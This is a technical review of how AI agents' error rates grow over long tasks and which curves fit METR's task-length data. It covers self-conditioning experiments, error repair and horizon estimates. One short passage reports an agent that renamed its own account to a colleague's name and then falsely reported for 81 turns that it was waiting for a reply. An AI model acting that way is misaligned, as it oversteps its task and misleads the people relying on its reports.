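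A failure rate fitted to whole-task results already accounts for mistakes the agent later fixes. An analyst who counts wrong steps in transcripts and assumes each one makes the task fail would estimate this agent's half-life at a tenth of its actual value.

The calculation assumes that no other errors affect the run. Suppose the agent also makes a minor slip in 2% of steps, such as writing itself an inaccurate note. A slip doesn't make the task fail by itself, but the agent never corrects its slips, and each one stays in the context and raises the rate of serious errors for the rest of the run.

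| Added to the serious-error rate by each slip | Half-life without repair | Half-life with 90% repair | Gain from repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 steps | 346 steps | 10 times |
| 1 percentage point | 30 | 185 | 6 times |
| 2 percentage points | 28 | 148 | 5 times |
| 10 percentage points | 22 | 83 | 4 times |
| The slip ends the run | 17 | 31 | 2 times |

The gain shrinks because repair keeps runs going longer, which gives slips more time to accumulate. The last row shows the limit, since the success rate cannot fall below the chance of a run with no slips and no unrepaired serious errors, however harmful the slips are.

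Growth is faster if errors also breed more errors of their own kind. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a recurrence in which every earlier error adds an amount c to the error rate of each later step. If the rate is q at the start, it becomes approximately

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

at step t. With q = 2% and c = 0.01, the error rate is 5.4% at step 100 and 14.5% at step 200. The paper offers the recurrence as an intuition and does not fit it to data. It also cannot hold for long, since the rate would eventually pass 100%.

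The speed of repair matters too, because an error can do damage until the agent repairs it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost for good. Without repair, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of cleaning up a contaminated run, about 64% survive, because it then repairs five errors for every one that becomes fatal. The parameters are invented, but the model shows why an evaluator needs to know both how often an agent repairs its errors and how long it takes.

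### Planting errors in a running total

When errors cluster in an ordinary run, one error may have led to the next, or the task may have been hard throughout. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated these explanations by inserting errors themselves. They used a deliberately simple task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the word's value and adds that value to a running total.

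The team tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, each on 100 sequences. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its sequences without a mistake by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the sequences went on. The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its own previous total, so a wrong total did not automatically make later turns wrong.

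To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the chat history with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which suggests that the length of the context contributed to the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Harder sequences cannot explain this effect, because the researchers decided which answers would be wrong.

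Larger models performed better on long tasks, but they were not better at handling earlier mistakes. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, all without a reasoning mode, were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was correct, but they lost accuracy as errors replaced those answers.

In thinking mode, however, where the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern in their context. The researchers also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and in the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

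To correct earlier errors, the researchers asked models to recheck the running total before each turn. This helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Showing models only their most recent turns worked better, and accuracy improved as they were shown fewer turns. This works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but would fail in tasks that depend on information from much earlier.

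Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% so soon. That figure counts only sequences without any mistakes, in which the model has no earlier errors of its own to condition on. It therefore depends on the rate of first mistakes, which a longer context may affect. Self-conditioning would lower the success rate if the task tolerated some wrong totals or let the model correct them, but the study counts a sequence as a failure even if the model later corrects its mistake.

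### Tracking separate kinds of error in a ledger

An overall error rate can hide a decline in one part of a step when the others are stable. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, therefore scored the parts separately in a ledger of 400 records. For each record, Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, had to write a count of the records so far, copy a code and a random token, and add two integers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Its context included its own earlier answers. Serval ran 20 sequences on each of two machines.

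The count was correct on all 8,000 lines on both machines. Errors in copying the code and adding the integers stayed at about 0.4% per step on the first machine, although the data do not rule out a doubling over the run. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second half.

Much of this rise came from the task getting harder rather than from errors carrying over. Only late records can repeat a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The model also began to report new codes as duplicates after it had seen many codes. On the first machine, it did this for 1 of 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 of 3,740 afterwards.

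Serval also recounted the errors using only steps with no earlier error of any kind, which gives the hazard rate that matters for a strict task. The first machine made 3 errors in 2,682 such steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it, and the second machine gave a similar result. The hazard seems to rise even in clean runs, but eight errors on one machine and seven on the other are too few to measure by how much.

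In a follow-up, about 100 steps into the run, Serval changed the count in one of the model's own answers to a value ten too high. In all 20 sequences, the model kept counting from the wrong value. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later message, all 20 returned to the correct value within two steps. This kind of carry-over differs from self-conditioning. Every later count is wrong, but the model still adds one correctly each time, so the rate of new errors need not rise.

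A single error that carries forward can badly distort a failure rate calculated from individual lines. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every message, the model lost count in all 20 sequences on both machines. On one machine, 63% of the lines had a wrong count, but the chance of a first counting error was 0.7% per step, so using 63% as the hazard rate would overstate it by a factor of about 90.

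Reminders also prevented errors under this repeated disruption. In sequences of 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 with the irrelevant text, in none when an exact reminder followed that text every time, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error worked less reliably. Of the 15 sequences in which Serval tried it, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, four recovered but later relapsed, and five never recovered. In another, the recovery lasted less than five steps, and in the last, the reminder came too late to judge its effect.

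An experimenter who knew the right answer gave the reminders, so they show how much a model can recover when given correct information, but not whether an agent could find that information itself. The study is a single-author preprint on one artificial task, and its main results come from one small model. The task's counter only goes up by one, which may be why it stayed accurate for so much longer than the running totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

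### Sudden drops in accuracy on long outputs

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested larger commercial models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each task repeated one operation many times, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet or adding two long integers digit by digit. The two Gemini models also multiplied strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table. The models could not use calculators or run code. The team usually posed 100 problems at each length and marked an answer correct only if all of it was right.

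A constant error rate failed to fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 positions. Hou and colleagues describe the curves with

S(N) = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N − 1))

where N is the number of positions, β₀ is the error rate at the start, and α sets how fast the error rate grows with length. If α is 1, the formula reduces to the constant-hazard model. The fitted values ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. To see how sharp the resulting drop can be, take β₀ = 0.0005 and α = 1.02. Accuracy is then 94% at 50 positions, 70% at 100 and below 1% at 200. A constant hazard that also gives 94% at 50 positions would give 77% at 200.

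The evidence against a constant error rate is much stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. Three other two-parameter curves fitted about equally well, and one of them had the best score on 14 of the 19 combinations.

Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but their results do not require this. Only fully correct answers count, so an error that spreads to later positions cannot lower the score further. The drop means that answers with no errors so far become more likely to go wrong, and the paper's formula produces this by letting the error rate depend on the length of the whole string. Perhaps every letter is harder to process in a long string, for instance because the model loses its place. Errors at different positions could then still be independent for strings of a given length. The paper leaves the mechanism open.

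If length has this effect, the first 50 letters of a 200-letter string are harder than a 50-letter string. That would violate the assumption that a short task behaves like the opening part of a longer one, which Zhao (2026) calls the prefix assumption in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Estimating a hazard rate from a curve of success against task length depends on this assumption. METR's data cannot test it because they never include the same task at two lengths, but experiments with letter strings could, by comparing accuracy on the same opening letters in short and long strings.

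Accuracy can drop in a similar way on pure copying. *SepSeq* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reproduced lists of up to 256 numbers perfectly, but only 14% of lists with 257 to 512 numbers. If the error rate per number were constant, 14% accuracy at the middle of that range would imply 37% at half the length, where the model made no errors. The thinking version of the model did worse than the ordinary one and began to fail on shorter lists, so the advantage of reasoning models on running totals does not extend to every repetitive task.

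*Staying on Task* (2026) covers a wider range of context lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Over that range, accuracy fell by an average of 62.8% in relative terms. The best model, from DeepSeek, fell from 91% to 55%. Part of the decline reflects extra work as well as longer context, because the tasks include sorting lists of identifiers, and longer inputs contain more items to sort.

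### Step-level evidence from realistic tasks

Realistic agent tasks rarely have one correct action at each step, which makes errors harder to define. Most studies therefore rely on people or models to label transcripts. Wang and colleagues, for example, had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin.

In the runs from Who&When, which supplied most of the sample, the mistake that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of another 67% of the run later. Across the whole sample, 42% of the original mistakes were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were invented facts or results. In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents retried, replanned or otherwise responded in 34 runs, but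 none of these responses fully removed the mistake. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

Wang and colleagues describe a transcript from another collection in which a bad early choice made later steps useless. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report was a minor error at most, but by then the run had little chance of success.

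These figures can't be used as the repair rate in the calculation above, because a run in which the agent repairs its only serious mistake usually succeeds and so never enters a collection of failures. Wang and colleagues also report no systematic human check of Claude's labels. In 88 runs, the origin Claude chose could be compared with the decisive mistake marked by human labellers, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of them. The study does suggest that going back to an earlier state is often not enough. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in another 56 the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it.

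Comparing runs of the same task gives better evidence of carry-over, because the difficulty of the task stays the same. Wang and colleagues cite such a comparison for Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. A call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual sequence if the previous call had done so. But a departure is not necessarily an error, and after one departure the usual next call may no longer make sense. They also cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent. With GPT-4, it eventually succeeded at 90.5% of its edits, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap probably arises because edits that fail once tend to be harder.

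Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in labelled failures from three agent benchmarks. They counted runs in which an agent kept repeating a mistake until it failed, and judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores). Agents can also repeat a mistake because they don't know what else to do, so these shares are rough upper estimates of the effect isolated by planting errors.

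Finding mistakes also seems to get harder as runs get longer. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge each step in an agent's transcript, models were 11 to 22 points less accurate at locating the first error on the longest quarter of transcripts. If agents have the same trouble with their own transcripts, they will repair a smaller share of their errors as a long run goes on, and a repair rate measured on short tasks will be too high for long ones.

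Shortening or reorganising the context does not reliably solve the problem. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, while repeatedly replacing their history with a shorter version. The agents succeeded less often as the space allowed for the history shrank, especially on longer tasks, even though they could look up the lost information again. Khanal and colleagues gave ten models an added memory, and on long tasks it either reduced the share of work they completed or made no difference.

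Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and begins to loop or contradict itself. They detected meltdowns in up to 19% of runs, with the highest rates among the strongest models. Their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within five calls. It would miss an agent that keeps repeating one call and could flag one that is sensibly trying several tools, so the figure is weak evidence of how often errors build on one another.

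### What repeated operations can show about varied work

The controlled experiments show that the hazard rate can rise even when every step requires the same simple operation, and that errors in the context can cause further errors in some models. Transcripts of varied work are weaker evidence for both points, because later steps differ from earlier ones and nobody assigns the errors at random.

The size of these effects is unlikely to carry over to more varied work. A history of a hundred answers in identical format resembles a set of worked examples, and models learn from examples in their context. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this ability produces self-conditioning. An agent that reads files, writes code and runs tests has a more varied history, so a past error may have less influence on its next action. But such work, unlike keeping a running total, also involves plans and designs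 that can go wrong early.

Repetitive tests without tools also leave out two of the main ways agents keep error rates down. A program with a mistake in it will often crash or fail a test, which gives the agent a chance to fix it, but a wrong total produces no error message. An agent that can run code could also avoid most of the repeated steps by writing a short script to keep the ledger or add the numbers.

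The error rates can also differ widely. In another test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 added up 2,176 values in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 additions. An agent deciding which of forty files contains a bug could have a much higher error rate. None of the three experiments included a model released after 2025, and the strongest evidence of self-conditioning comes from models that answered without reasoning first. A forecaster should therefore not assume that current reasoning agents share the effect.

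An evaluator could test for carry-over in realistic work by copying a run at some midpoint, planting an error in one copy, and continuing each copy many times. The share of continuations in which the agent fixes the planted error would estimate its repair rate, and the difference in success rate between the two copies would show how much the error lowers success overall. The planted errors would need to resemble the agent's own, because obvious mistakes are easier to repair than plausible ones.

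## Choosing a curve that links task length to success

An evaluator who knows how often an agent completes one-hour tasks may want to estimate how often it would complete one-minute or one-week tasks. This requires a curve relating task length to success rate, and researchers have proposed four for METR's data. The exponential and Weibull curves come from survival analysis. METR fits a log-logistic curve. The fourth curve is a special case of the log-logistic, derived from a simple model of the hardest subtask in each task.

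The curves are easiest to compare when task length is in multiples of the agent's 50% horizon. Here, u is the time a task takes a human divided by that horizon, so a task four times as long as the horizon has u = 4. Every curve gives 50% success at u = 1, but the curves differ in how fast success rises as tasks get shorter and falls as they get longer.

### The exponential

With the same independent risk at every subtask, Ord's constant-hazard model gives

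S = 2^(−u)

The horizon for a success rate p is ln p / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives the exponential some support beyond Ord's comparison by eye with METR's data. It tested nine models on generated tasks of increasing length, in 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, an exponential in whole steps fitted better than a threshold or a straight line, on a score that penalises extra parameters. In the other eight, strong models had almost perfect success rates up to a critical length, after which the rates dropped. The comparison left out the Weibull and log-logistic curves. Generated tasks of one type also probably differ less in difficulty than METR's tasks, which would favour the exponential.

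### The Weibull curve and Ord's change of view

The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, κ:

S = 2^(−u^κ)

If κ is 1, the curve is exponential. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task gets longer, in proportion to t^(κ − 1). At κ = 0.6, it drops by 24% each time the length doubles. Taken literally, this means that an agent that reaches the later subtasks is less likely to fail on each of them than on the earlier ones. For example, an agent might be most likely to fail while working out what the task requires.

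Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026. According to Zhao's summary, κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for the human testers. Hamilton suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through its first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models have a higher background failure rate throughout.

In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate, contrary to his earlier hypothesis. He pointed out that the Weibull curve always fits at least as well as the exponential, because it includes the exponential as a special case. The analysis convinced him because κ was statistically significantly below 1 for every model.

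That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models attempted largely the same tasks. If the long tasks in the suite happen to be easy for their length, every model's κ will come out too low. Kwa and colleagues made the same point about the horizons, whose errors are highly correlated between models.

Ord describes the models' values of κ as clustering around 0.6 and changing little as models improved. The growth in time horizons came from the curve's other parameter, which scales the hazard rate at all lengths. He was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. A low, human-like κ would explain this perfectly, but the model's estimated κ was similar to that of other models. He suspected there was too little data on any single model.

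### METR's log-logistic curve

In the same notation, METR's curve is

S = 1 / (1 + u^β)

Kwa and colleagues at METR adapted their curve from item response theory, not from a model of subtasks. Item response theory is a set of methods for educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. These methods usually estimate difficulty from the answers. METR instead uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so it can express an agent's ability as a length of time.

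The curve is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Doubling a task's length divides the odds by 2^β. The horizon for a success rate p is ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β) times the 50% horizon.

METR's curve usually implies a falling hazard rate too. If β is 1, the hazard at length t is 1/(H + t), where H is the 50% horizon, so it halves between t = 0 and t = H. The hazard also falls throughout if β is below 1, but it rises before falling if β is above 1. Zhao estimates β at 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5 on METR's original suite. With β at 1.11, the hazard would peak at about 14% of the 50% horizon.

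### Hilton's hardest-subtask model

A long task has more subtasks than a short one, so it is more likely to include a very hard one. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's 2025 paper, builds a model on this idea, approximating a task's difficulty by that of its hardest subtask. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of contests, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the competitors' strengths.

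Suppose a task has n subtasks, and give the agent a strength of m. Draw n random numbers for the task and m for the agent, all from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its largest number exceeds the task's largest. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the largest overall, and m of them belong to the agent, so

P(success) = m / (m + n)

The choice of distribution makes no difference. An agent with a strength of 50 completes 50% of tasks with 50 subtasks, 33% of those with 100 and 20% of those with 200. If the number of subtasks is proportional to human time, the formula becomes 1/(1 + u), which is METR's curve with β fixed at 1. The model therefore avoids one of Ord's objections to METR's curve, that the curve has two free parameters while the exponential has one.

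Hilton tested the predicted slope by running METR's fitting code. Across 14 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the slopes averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, with only two above 1. The slope for the human testers was 0.56. Hilton suggests that errors in the recorded task lengths flatten the curves, which would explain why most slopes are below 1. METR later explained that, until March 2026, the code included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which may also have contributed.

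The slope also depends on the tasks. Zhao finds slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 models on METR's original suite but for only one of 20 on the larger suite. A predicted slope of "about 1" is consistent with both sets of results, but it would be hard to distinguish from a predicted slope of 0.8.

Ord welcomed the use of random difficulties but found it odd to compare only the highest numbers. In his reply to Hilton, he preferred a gauntlet, in which the agent faces the subtasks one by one, each with its own randomly drawn chance of success. He did not know what curve this would produce. If the chances are drawn independently, the curve is again exponential, because the expected product of n independent chances is the average chance to the power n, however much the individual chances vary.

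Hilton's curve differs because one draw affects every subtask. Suppose the agent's largest number exceeds 98% of all possible subtask numbers. The agent then has a 98% chance of completing each subtask, independently of the others, and completes all n with probability 0.98^n. If its largest number always stayed at that level, Hilton's model would match Ord's. But the number varies from attempt to attempt, and averaging over that variation gives a success probability of m/(m + n). This is the same formula, a/(a + n), that applies when task difficulty follows a beta distribution with b = 1.

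Hilton acknowledges that the constant-hazard model doesn't account for recovery from small errors, and that his own doesn't account for failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. A better model would give longer tasks both more subtasks and harder ones, but he thinks the data are too noisy to fit the extra parameters and recommends keeping a two-parameter S-shaped curve for now. Ord called the constant hazard a null hypothesis and expected another model to outperform it eventually.

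### What each curve implies at the same 50% horizon

The table sets all the curves to the same 50% horizon, H. The column for β = 1 is also Hilton's model.

| | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.9 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at H/10 | 93% | 92% | 84% | 91% | 86% |
| Success at H/4 | 84% | 82% | 74% | 80% | 75% |
| Success at 4H | 6% | 9% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
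| Success at 10H | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| 80% horizon | H/3.1 | H/3.5 | H/6.6 | H/4 | H/5.7 |
| 90% horizon | H/6.6 | H/8.1 | H/23 | H/9 | H/16 |
| 99% horizon | H/69 | H/110 | H/1,160 | H/99 | H/312 |
| 99.9% horizon | H/693 | H/1,430 | H/54,200 | H/999 | H/5,620 |

On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, the Weibull with κ = 0.6 and the log-logistic with β = 1 give almost identical success rates, and the exponential gives less than a third of either. The 99% horizons of the exponential and the log-logistic are fairly close, but the Weibull's is about 12 times shorter than the log-logistic's. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is 10 minutes under the exponential, 7 minutes under the log-logistic and 37 seconds under the Weibull.

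The reason is that on very short tasks, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to u^κ under the Weibull and u^β under the log-logistic. To cut that chance tenfold, the task must be 10 times shorter if the exponent is 1, but 46 times shorter if it is 0.6.

The gap between the Weibull and the log-logistic also depends on how their parameters are paired. Curves fitted to the same data should be about equally steep at the 50% horizon, which pairs a Weibull with κ = 0.6 with a log-logistic with β = 0.83. The Weibull's horizon is then shorter by a factor of about 5 at 99% success and 13 at 99.9%. Ord gives a factor of 20 at 99%. Hamilton gives factors of 10 and 100 but labels both 99.9% success, so one of the labels must be wrong. An analyst should recompute the gap from the parameters actually fitted.

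Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of 1 to 0.77, or a κ of 0.82 to 0.63. METR calculates both horizons from the fitted β, so this finding is not independent evidence for any curve.

### Why METR's data cannot settle the choice

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are nearly the same where most of the informative data lie. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven of the 14 models, and a combined analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. Ord still leaned slightly towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. He thought the more important conclusion might be that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

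Results on short tasks could in principle show which curve fits better. At a hundredth of the 50% horizon, the Weibull with κ = 0.6 gives 95.7% success and the equally steep log-logistic gives 97.9%. With one run per task, it would take about 270 independent tasks near that length to make the difference twice its standard error, but METR's larger suite has only 228 tasks of all lengths. The tasks would also need almost perfect instructions and scoring, since one broken task in 50 would lower the success rate by about as much as the difference between the curves. For these reasons, Kwa and colleagues did not report horizons at 95% or above.

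Long tasks are also scarce. The suite has none over 30 hours, so it can't test an agent with a 12-hour horizon on tasks longer than 2.5 times that horizon. A shortage of long tasks can distort the fit even near the 50% point. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% (±15 percentage points) of the tasks lasting one to two hours. Its estimated 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it completed none of the tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

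All four curves also assume that success falls smoothly as task length increases, which the data may contradict. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relation between human time and difficulty take a more flexible shape, the same for all 26 models in their analysis. The fitted shape was close to METR's straight line on a logarithmic scale over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for the models, although the longer ones take a person 15 times as long. No choice of κ or β can produce a flat stretch in the middle of a curve.

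To check whether the extra flexibility was just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the suite into families of similar tasks and predicted the results on families held out of the fit. Their two flexible models had lower average errors than METR's approach on all twelve measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For those models, the flat stretch matters more than the choice between an exponential and a Weibull. The researchers take this stretch to mean that going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The result comes from a preprint that reanalyzes a single suite, so the flat stretch might reflect which tasks METR happened to include at those lengths.

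### How modelling choices change METR's horizons

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note in which Alexander Barry refitted METR's data in about ten ways. He did not try the exponential, but he did try the Weibull, a log-logistic with one slope for all models, a version that capped success at 99.5%, and several methods that assume no formula.

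For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results stayed within METR's existing confidence intervals, which are wide. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested at the time, was affected most because few tasks were long enough to constrain its curve.

Much of the sensitivity comes from easy tasks. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. Barry tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This could only make Opus 4.6 look more capable, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The curve had become steeper, which brought the two horizons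 closer together.

Barry also compared how well the methods predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The log-logistic with a shared slope did best, and the Weibull and most other versions of the log-logistic did about as well as one another. Nguyen and Fithian found the same advantage for a shared slope on eleven of their twelve measures. This suggests that most of the differences between models' fitted slopes, and therefore between their ratios of 80% to 50% horizons, are noise. Noise may also explain Ord's puzzle about Opus 4.5.

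Errors in the recorded task lengths may matter more than the choice of formula. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes with METR's curve. The corrected horizon was 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull and 7 hours 51 minutes with the shared slope, so the three results differed by only about 15%. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

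Task selection had an effect of similar size. Leaving out METR's published tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, a ranking that applies to 50% and 80% horizons. At 99%, the choice between plausible curves changes the estimated horizon by a factor of 5 to 12, more than any of the other choices he tested did at 50% or 80%.

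### The human success curve

METR's human testers produced the shallowest curve. They still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, which is eight times their 50% horizon. A constant hazard would predict 0.4% at that length. Ord's 2025 paper gives 6%, but that is the value at six hours, so people depart from the exponential even more than he reported. The fitted Weibull (κ = 0.37) predicts 22% and the fitted log-logistic (β = 0.56) predicts 24%, both much closer to the observed rate.

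These parameters are not a reliable measure of how well people recover from errors. Kwa and colleagues paid testers to spend up to eight hours on a task. They would have expected a 50% horizon of about that length and consider the measured value artificially low. The payment scheme rewarded testers for guessing quickly or for abandoning a task for one they expected to pay more, and some testers lacked the expertise their task required. Failures from these causes can happen on tasks of any length, which flattens the curve. Pooling testers of different ability, an explanation Ord had already suggested, can flatten it further.

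Ord notes that a shallow curve is neither better nor worse in itself. If a person and an AI model had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

Comparisons between the model and human curves depend heavily on their slopes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures models by the task length at which their curve crosses the human one. Models are more reliable than the human testers on tasks shorter than this. The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The slopes explain part of this difference. If a model's slope is 1 and the human slope is 0.56, the crossing point grows as the 50% horizon to the power 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. Doubling the horizon then multiplies the crossing point by 4.8, which alone would shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to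 about three. If the testers had been paid differently, the human slope and the growth rate of the crossing point would probably both have been different.

### Several explanations for a falling hazard

A fitted κ below 1 describes how success changes across tasks of different lengths, but it does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a single task. Ord's title and Hamilton's reading of the human curve therefore claim more than the fits support.

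An agent's hazard may actually fall during a run, perhaps because understanding the task is the riskiest part. But the hazard could also be constant within every task and differ between tasks, which Zhao proves can produce exactly the same curve. The agent's strength could also vary between attempts, as in Hilton's model, and long tasks may contain more routine work per hour than short ones.

Errors in the recorded lengths have a similar effect. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard, but each task's true length is either three times its recorded length or a third of it, with equal probability. METR finds about this much error in its researchers' estimates of task length, and less in the lengths it timed. These errors alone would make the hazard appear to fall. The agent's 80% horizon would appear to be a quarter of its 50% horizon instead of a third, and its success rate at four times the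 50% horizon would be 23% instead of 6%.

Failures unrelated to task length also flatten the curve. Suppose 5% of runs fail at the start because of a fault in the test environment, and the hazard is constant in the others. The 80% horizon is then 3.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 90% horizon is 12 times shorter. There is no 99% horizon, because at least 5% of runs fail however short the task is.

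The explanation matters when an evaluator has a particular task in mind. Jonas Moss fitted a model in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Zhao reports that, in this model, the 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty differed by about an order of magnitude from the horizon averaged over all tasks. The average curve is therefore a poor guide to the chance of success on a task known to be of typical difficulty for its length.

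The reason the hazard falls also affects the value of dividing up the work. With κ = 0.6, an agent completes 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon. Suppose a manager splits such a task into four equal stages and gives each to a fresh copy of the agent. If the hazard falls because an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on, each copy starts again at the riskiest point and has a 50% chance of completing its stage, so the whole task succeeds only 6% of the time. If the hazard is constant within each task and the fall comes entirely from differences between tasks, splitting the work leaves the success rate at 20%.

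## Using repeated runs to tell hard tasks from chance failures

An agent that completes half of the one-hour tasks in a suite might pass the same half every time, or it might have an even chance at each task. A commenter on Sourbut's post about the pool of subtasks asked whether there is a fixed set of subtasks that the agent can never do, or whether every subtask carries some risk of an error that it can't undo. The commenter suggested running each task several times and looking for success rates other than 0 and 100%. Sourbut replied that he had not checked METR's data for this.

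An agent that passes about 50 of 100 tasks might always pass the same 50, or it might have an even chance at every task. One run per task can't distinguish these possibilities, but a second run can. Both runs would succeed on 50 tasks in the first case and on only about 25 in the second.

### Measuring agreement between runs

Write p for the agent's chance of completing a particular task. Over a set of tasks, the single-run success rate is the average of p. The rate at which two runs of the same task both succeed, pass^2, is the average of p². The amount by which pass^2 exceeds the square of the single-run rate S is the variance of p between tasks. Dividing it by its largest possible value gives the correlation between two runs of the same task:

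correlation between runs = (pass^2 − S²) / (S × (1 − S))

The result is 0 if every task has the same chance of success, and 1 if the agent either always passes or always fails any given task.

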